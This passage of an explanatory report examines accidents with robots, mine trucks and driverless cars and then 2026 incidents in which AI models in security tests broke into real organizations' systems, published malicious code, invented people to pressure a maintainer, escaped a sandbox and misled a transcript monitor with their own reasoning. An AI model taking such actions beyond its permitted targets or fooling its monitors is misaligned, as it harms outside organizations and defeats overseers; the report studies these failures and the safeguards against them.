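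An intermediary would still raise concerns about power, because it would hold the identities of everyone who uses an agent. If banks, shops and government offices also refused agents without an approved identifier, whoever issued the identifiers could shut out a competitor or a critic. The market is already concentrated, with nearly all the agents in the index running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In auto mode and Auto-review, the company that supplies the agent also supplies the model that approves its actions. If that company also held the only logs, nobody else could check whether the approvals were sound.

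Customers can reduce this dependence by keeping their own copies of the logs, which Codex can export to a system they choose. They can also keep full records only for actions that could do serious harm, and delete the rest after a few weeks. For identifiers that work across the internet, someone would still have to decide who may look up an agent's owner, on what grounds, and who checks those grounds. Chan and colleagues leave these rules as an open question.

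## Accidents with robots and vehicles when the surroundings were not as assumed

Records matter most after an accident, when investigators use them to work out which assumption about the surroundings was false. The earliest such investigations involving robots followed the deaths of two factory workers in places where the machines' designers had assumed nobody would be.

### Over the fence

Robert Williams worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where an automated system fetched parts from tall storage racks. According to newspaper accounts of the lawsuit over his death, the system was giving wrong stock counts in January 1979, so Williams climbed into a rack to get the parts himself. A one-ton transfer machine that was still running hit him on the head and killed him. In 1983 a jury accepted that the machine lacked adequate safeguards, such as a sound to warn people that it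 was close, and ordered the manufacturer, Litton Industries, to pay his family $10 million.

At a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, a fence surrounded a robot, and opening the gate cut the power. In July 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker, went in to check the robot, which was not working properly. According to press accounts of the official inquiry, he climbed over the fence instead of opening the gate, so the gate switch did not cut the power, and he then accidentally switched the robot on. Its arm pushed him against another machine and killed him.

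Nobody knows why Urada climbed over. A worker may avoid a gate that cuts the power because they want to watch a fault as it happens or avoid a slow restart. People also have the most reason to enter a robot's cell when the robot is malfunctioning, so they are most likely to be inside when its movements are hardest to predict.

In 1983 Japan added rules on industrial robots to its workplace safety ordinance, and the US industry published its first robot safety standard in 1986. Many factories now also use lockout, in which each worker who enters the machine's area puts a personal padlock on the power switch, and the machine cannot start until that worker comes out and removes the padlock. Lockout protects workers however they got in, but only if they use the padlock.

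### A junction that existed only in the computer

People who drive in the same zone as driverless mine trucks have to know where the trucks will go. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the Western Australian regulator WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a water cart. A controller had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop around to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The cart's driver, coming the other way, did not expect the truck to turn. The truck detected the cart but was moving at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the cart's driver with minor injuries.

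The cart had a screen for tracking the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of that path when the two vehicles collided. The regulator found that the mine had no adequate process for managing changes to its roads. The assumption that the map matched the ground became false when someone released the new loop for use, and the controller could have sent a truck there at any time after that.

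*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) dates this collision to August 2014 and includes it among 53 official summaries of incidents with driverless trucks. In 18 of these incidents, a human-driven vehicle entered the stretch of road reserved for a driverless truck, and seven of the 18 ended in a collision. Several drivers had misread their screens. One was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats instead of watching the road. A display that lets drivers monitor the trucks can therefore distract them from the trucks themselves.

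In another incident, a driver passed less than 10 meters in front of a turning truck and drove on without reporting it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to brake. If so, the truck's reliable braking had changed how people behaved around it, which is harder to notice than someone climbing a fence. The researchers point out that the same behavior could be fatal if the truck lost traction.

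Ten of the 53 incidents involved a loss of traction on wet roads. In one, someone had put too much water on a ramp, and analysis of its data showed that the truck had operated as designed. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, one truck slid into another in heavy rain, with no people nearby. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* notes that the state's code of practice had only a general line about suspending work in bad weather.

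### A safety driver who was not watching

When designers do not trust an agent's model of its surroundings, they often assign a person to catch its mistakes. Uber did this with the test cars it ran on public streets in Tempe, Arizona. On March 18, 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

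The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier track each time, so it never predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive, it recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

At 43 miles per hour, the car would have been about 107 meters from her when it first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, and about 23 meters away when it recognized the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact. Hard braking from that speed on a dry road takes about 26 meters, so the car had ample room to stop at first but too little by the time it recognized the danger. Uber had also programmed the car to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in.

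The operator was looking down toward her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video, and that less than five months earlier Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but the NTSB found that supervisors rarely reviewed such recordings. By reviewing them, Uber could have discovered before anyone died that the operator was failing to monitor the car.

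The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. They also faulted the company for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to watch a machine less closely the longer it works well. Anthropic's testers similarly approved more dangerous commands late in a session than early on. An operator can reasonably be held responsible for watching a video, but a plan that needs someone to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving relies on an assumption about the environment that employers have good reason to doubt.

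Uber changed both the agent and the supervision. It told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing self-driving cars on public roads, and NHTSA (2020) replied by letter the following March.

### Pulling over with someone underneath

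After a crash, a driverless car must either stay put or clear the road. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a car run by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too. According to Cruise, the car wrongly identified the crash as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her along.

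Pulling over normally puts a car in a safe state. Here it was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the car's sensors and software failed to establish that. Suppose, for illustration, that dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her can't be that sure nobody is there.

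Cruise recalled its 950 cars the following month to change how they respond after a collision, so that they would stay still in a case like this. The new rule is more specific than the general one it replaced, but staying still can also be dangerous if the car is on fire or on a railway crossing.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The car's cameras had recorded the dragging, but the regulators did not learn everything at first. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. According to Fortune (2024), the firm found that Cruise meant to play the full video in its meetings with regulators, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video.

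California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere and that its chief executive resigned.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. This conclusion warrants some caution because Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) observes that the firm's report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

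Cruise described the dragging in a later report to NHTSA 30 days after the crash. But its cars stayed on the road for three weeks while the regulators had an incomplete account of why one of them had dragged someone. A record protects other people only once it reaches a body with the power to act on it, so regulators need direct access to the original data instead of a company's presentation of it.

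### Stopped, but not switched off

Mine trucks stop when they lose contact with the control system, which is usually safe. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes how this went wrong in a near miss in Western Australia:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped.
2. The controllers believed that none of the trucks nearby could restart by themselves. They sent two operators to drive these two away by hand.
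3. Staff then deactivated, in the control system, the vehicles that had lost contact.
4. The two trucks had never lost contact. They were waiting because the system kept a safety zone around other vehicles that had. When staff deactivated the last of those, the zone disappeared.
5. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off while the operators were trying to board.

One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way. The trucks had indicator lights that showed whether they had paused temporarily or were in a suspended state, in which people could approach, but neither operator looked at the lights. The trucks did not detect the people about to board.

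Like Urada, the operators approached the machines because something had gone wrong. The controllers, trying to help, then removed the only thing keeping the trucks still. The regulator told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck, to make those states recognizable in the field, and to assess the risks before letting staff override safety controls. It also asked for more robust communication networks. A truck that stayed still until the person beside it released it, as with lockout, would have been safe despite the controllers' mistake.

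### When the traffic lights went out

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit large parts of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that it affected 130,000 customers at its peak and that Waymo cars stood in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of the cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve around them.

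The cars had a rule to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer in streets that were already congested.

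A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and its remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks once every 100 minutes, so 10 requests arrive each minute and no car waits long. In a power cut, each car asks after every 10 minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 100 requests a minute, more than the staff can answer. The queue therefore grows until about 600 cars are driving and the other 400 are stopped, each waiting nearly seven minutes for an answer.

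A test with one car would not reveal this problem, because the car would ask for help, receive an answer within seconds and continue. Each car can count on a prompt answer only if the others do not need help at the same time, and cars that depend on the same traffic lights, phone network or software will often need it together.

The cars' caution made things worse here, because hundreds of cars waiting for a person's confirmation before crossing can block roads that ambulances and fire engines need. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that it then began giving them information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the cars do without a person's confirmation.

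Waymo could also monitor the length of the queue and take cars off the road before it grows too long. That would help when the queue grows for other reasons, such as a phone network failure, as long as the order to pull over still reaches the cars. The city could fit traffic signals with backup batteries, which would also help human drivers.

### Closed freeway lanes

Road crews can change a freeway overnight, and a driverless car has to detect and respond to the change. Waymo's cars entered freeway work zones at least 13 times in April and May 2026, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps, and on May 18 seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognize the work zone or given higher priority to avoiding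 other hazards on the freeway.

Waymo's safety committee met the day after the May incidents and restricted freeway driving. The company then updated the software to recognize work zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff do more if a car entered one. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25.

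The problem came back, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In a separate incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Starting November 11, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states. As of November 30, it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars but had no final fix.

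The ban removes freeways from the cars' operational design domain without changing the cars. It is blunt, but unlike the June update, it doesn't depend on the car recognizing cones. Road agencies could also publish closures in machine-readable form. Crews had planned the Phoenix closures in advance, so that information existed before any car arrived. But a published list would have to match the cones on the road, or it would fail as the mine's map did.

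Most of the reported cases in which Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses happened after the company had deployed a software fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA is now investigating whether that fix failed. The article also describes a collision that happened after a car followed a police officer's directions and its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked. Waymo completed an update for that problem on November 6. After such a fix, the company should stage the original situation and many variations of it, since a few weeks without incidents may only mean that the situation has not come up.

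### Rare compared with what

The usual reply is that these cases are rare. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and nobody was hurt in the closed lanes in October and November. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a fall of more than 90% in the rate of truck incidents at the Jimblebar mine over the four years in which driverless trucks arrived. A few alarming accidents do not outweigh these records, and judging driverless trucks by the water cart accident alone overlooks the collisions that were avoided.

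But the size of the benefit depends on what people count. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, analyzed 998 incidents at a Western Australian mine. Trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless ones 866, a difference of about 11%. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite this same study for the 90% fall. The two figures needn't conflict, because the 90% figure compares the site at different times and the 11% figure compares two kinds of truck. The mine may have become safer for both kinds.

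Waymo's crash rate does not include the times its cars blocked intersections or entered closed lanes without hitting anyone. The apparent risk also depends on whether such events are counted per mile or per lane closure. Suppose a hypothetical fleet drives 10 million freeway miles, passes 2,000 lane closures and enters 11 of them. That is about one entry per 900,000 miles, which sounds negligible to a passenger. For the road crews, who stand in the closed lanes and have not chosen to ride in the car, it is about one entry per 180 closures.

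The 11 entries without an injury also do not prove that entering is safe. Even if the entries were independent, the result would be consistent with a chance of injury as high as 24% per entry. The evidence is weaker still because three of the entries happened on the same day.

Serious accidents are no better for calculating rates. Assuming Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles when one killed Herzberg, a standard 95% interval for their death rate runs from one per 540,000 miles to one per 119 million. That range includes the average for US drivers, about one per 80 million, as well as rates more than a hundred times worse. Yet investigators of that single crash established why the software failed to predict Herzberg's path, why the operator did not step in and why the company had not noticed that the operator wasn't watching.

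Investigators can do this because they have logs, video and witnesses for each accident. Calculating a rate would also require data on the harmless failures that nobody reports. Operators could collect it by logging every entry into a closed lane, every unanswered request for help and every person detected inside a fence, along with how many times each could have happened.

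## Incidents with software agents in misdescribed or open environments

Software agents usually leave a transcript of what they write and do, so a company can later count failures that nobody reported. Anthropic did this in July 2026 and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests that it had believed were sealed off from the internet. In August it found a fourth case. As with Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, no attacker was involved, and the models were working on the task that Anthropic had set them.

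### Told that there was no internet

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can find and use security weaknesses. The tester builds a fictional organization on a private network, hides a secret (the "flag") there and asks the model to retrieve it. To measure the models' full abilities, Anthropic ran these exercises without the filters that stop its released models from attacking computers, so outsiders were safe only as long as the network was closed.

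Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the partner that built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not list the systems the models were allowed to attack.

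| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How the run ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Entered an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded the real company's user data and changed some of it | The company's system stopped responding |
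| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan required a public software library | Published malicious code, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognized the company as real and stopped |

### Found months later

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day had found the first three incidents, the earliest from April. The fourth incident was from January. The first search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across only in August.

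Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test of the search. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the wider search.

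Anthropic found three of the incidents within two days of looking, so missing records explain little of the delay. Before July, it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. The first two affected organizations it reached hadn't noticed anything either. The public software library's own security system responded fastest, removing the malicious code within an hour.

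### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The models had received a false description of their environment, and security exercises often contain realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real.

How long a false description can excuse a model's mistake depends on what the model sees afterward. In an invented example, the prompt leads a model to put the chance that it is on the real internet at 1%. If each new clue is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, that chance rises to 17% after one clue, 80% after two and 99% after three. If simulations are realistic enough that each clue is only 1.2 times as likely on the real internet, the model needs 26 clues to reach even odds. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in its run. Unless most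 of the clues repeated one another, a model that weighed them fairly would have concluded long before the end that it was probably on the real internet.

Anthropic therefore tested how Mythos 5 had weighed its evidence. Researchers showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, about 1% of its actions.

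In another experiment, the researchers rewound the run to just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the code, edited the evidence and let the model continue. With clearer signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which it noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test network in about 45% of replays, the same as before. It dropped its original plan only when the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

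By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models themselves had two faults, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. The dishwashing robot weighs the chance of a mistake against the inconvenience of asking, and the two faults correspond to the two sides of that comparison. An agent with biased reasoning underestimates the chance of a mistake, while a reckless agent continues even when its own estimate of the risk is high enough that it should stop.

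In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. With those odds, continuing makes sense only if attacking a real organization is less than 20 times as bad as abandoning one test run. When a researcher asked why it was continuing anyway, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had arranged for it to take part. When the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still acted against it in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A notice that access was not permitted lowered this to 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. A message from the operator prohibiting access lowered it to zero. A list of permitted targets might well have prevented this incident, though that is less certain for Mythos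 5.

These percentages are rough because the replays start from a point the model had reached after hours of work, other AI models graded most of the results, and answers changed with the wording of the questions. Tools that examine a model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 was less sure than its written reasoning implied.

Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may tend to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Mythos 5's final training also omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the version without them much more usable, but Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake.

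### No way to give up

The early version of Opus 4.6 detected that it had made its task impossible and tried to end the run, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to end the run seven more times, and between attempts it searched for other machines. The only safe option for a conservative agent in its position would have been to do nothing until its budget ran out.

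The internal research model's case suggests that a working exit can matter a great deal. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model, its most recent, had stopped on its own. But when researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognized a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

They then went back to the point where the model had lost its target and changed the instructions so that it could end a broken task without a penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns in every replay. The two experiments started at different points in the run, so the option to quit may not account for the whole difference. The option worked less well once the model had begun to debate whether the internet was real, when it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays.

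### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also ran several monitors on the first three incidents to find out which would have caught them.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filters on released models | Blocks the run | Blocks the run | Blocks the run |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% of actions | Blocks 7% of actions |
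| Monitor that reads transcripts afterward | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Flags the run after the model describes the harm |

The filters have the best results, but testers could not have used them because they block a capture-the-flag exercise as soon as they process its instructions. Anthropic has since built live monitors that reliably catch what happened in these incidents. It knew what to look for when it built them, so they may do worse on unfamiliar problems.

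The monitor that reads transcripts afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that nothing around it was real, and the monitor treated this as true and classified the actions as harmless. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%.

Removing the reasoning from what the monitor sees won't work in every case, though. In the internal research model's run, the monitor flagged none of the actions and caught the incident only because the model wrote that it had done harm. A company could run such a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person review the run whenever either version flags something.

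Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's explanations, which may be why it did well on Mythos 5. Anthropic suspects that the classifier did badly on the internal research model because its instructions were not to block an exercise's intended activities, and this run looked like an ordinary exercise. A monitor that gets the same wrong description as the agent can make the same mistake.

Even honest reasoning can leave a monitor short of information, because models do not always write down everything they are thinking, as Anthropic acknowledges.

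### A sealed environment with an unknown flaw

OpenAI's incident in July began in an environment that really was isolated. Its models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Willison (2026), the aim was to get the solutions to the test.

Anthropic or Irregular could have found the open connection by testing for it before the exercise began. But OpenAI's environment would probably have passed such a test, because its description was correct as far as anyone knew. Only a second barrier, a monitor that can end the run, or the agent's own restraint can protect against an unknown flaw.

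Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident to test that restraint. None of eight Claude models carried out the attack. A version that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks that could be won by cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. Anthropic made the attack easy on purpose, so the simulation tested willingness more than skill.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a case much like Anthropic's, in tests with the same partner. A source told Axios that the test environments had internet access for realism, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. This doesn't quite match Anthropic's account, in which neither side knew the connection was open. In both versions, people at two organizations had different ideas of the same environment and did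 not compare them.

### Left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July, although no one had made a false statement about the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters.

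In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

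The task was again part of the problem. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to stay off outside systems or to avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need those instructions. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

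According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rates differ mostly because the two counts include different kinds of runs. AISI's runs all used one hard challenge with an open connection, whereas Anthropic's covered several models and many exercises, and most of its security tests have no connection. The lower rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a capable model will take such actions when it has both an open connection and a reason to use it.

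AISI's runs were not fully separate either. One agent left public messages that offered help and gave details of accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Opus 4.7 also found traces in the real company's system that Anthropic thinks other AI agents had left. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another case in September, in which a group of agents took over a little-known German wiki as a message board. Treating each run as independent assumes that agents have no shared place to write, which is false on the open internet.

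AISI noticed the problem on July 28, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI discovered the problem much faster than Anthropic discovered its own incidents, although a monitor designed for the test might have stopped the agents on the first day.

### Forms on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers milder cases from a wider range of work than security exercises, in which a model is asked to attack something. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, ran commands on a server by using a flaw in the server's software, reached data that required a fee or an access code, and got around the limits of its tool for reading web pages.

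Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company found minimal real-world effects and considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins. Still, the cases suggest that agents can behave this way without being instructed to attack, because they encounter forms and paywalls in ordinary office work.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since ended live web access in its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders during those tests but makes the tests somewhat less realistic. The October report also covers internal use, where an agent often needs the web to do its job.

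### Checks before and during a test

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The company now follows a set of practices and asks the same of every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each one. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This could reveal some flaws that checking the settings would miss, including the kind that OpenAI's models found.

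The tester should also confirm that the task can be solved. An agent whose target is offline tends to look for another way to finish, and in at least two of Anthropic's four incidents the target failed partway through the run, before the model turned to outsiders. It therefore makes sense to check the target during the run as well, and to give the agent a working way to stop.

Every prompt should state which targets and actions are permitted, and it should phrase limits as instructions rather than factual claims. If a prompt includes "You do not have internet access" but the connection is open, the model may reach a real website and conclude that it must be fake. "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not the connection is open, so a model that finds an open connection still has an instruction not to use it.

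However, an instruction can become less effective over a long run. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its permitted targets immediately before its next action, it stopped in 90% of replays. When they gave the reminder three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. They tested reminders in the middle of a run, not a rule in the opening prompt, but these runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so one sentence at the start seems a weak safeguard. The software around the agent could repeat the limits at regular intervals.

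Finally, a monitor should compare the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run against a list of what is permitted. If the model goes beyond that list, the monitor should end the run and alert a person. The list keeps the monitor from relying only on the model's own account, though the monitor may still need to be tested on transcripts like Mythos 5's.

AISI is making similar changes. It will require testers to justify internet access each time, and is adding finer network controls for tests that need it.

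### Whether isolation is enough

McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argues that the OpenAI incident was mainly about containment, that the same lessons apply to Anthropic's, and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Whatever a model believes about its surroundings, it can't attack a company that it can't reach, and a tester can check for an open connection in minutes.

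Anthropic nevertheless holds that Claude should behave well when isolation fails, and it has some evidence that training helps. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In other coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its sandbox in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

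Agents that misbehave in a third of runs are still far too unreliable, although the program that conducted the exercise was actively trying to provoke bad behavior. The newer models caused severe harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. They might be more careful with real companies. Or they might behave better in a test than outside it if they suspect that someone is watching, as in the absent-supervisor test. Sealed simulations are the safe place to study this, but they can't show which is true.

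There is a strong case for putting isolation first when testing dangerous abilities, because testers don't yet know how the model will behave. AISI takes this view, writing that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. Isolation helps less with an agent that books travel or files forms, because the agent needs access to real websites to be useful. Its operator can limit what it may do there, but some harmful actions will remain possible, and whether they happen depends on the agent.

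Much of the evidence on both sides comes from organizations that ran the tests or built the models. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation of its four incidents. METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Infosecurity Magazine reported that, the day before Anthropic announced the agreement, the Financial Times had revealed that the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.
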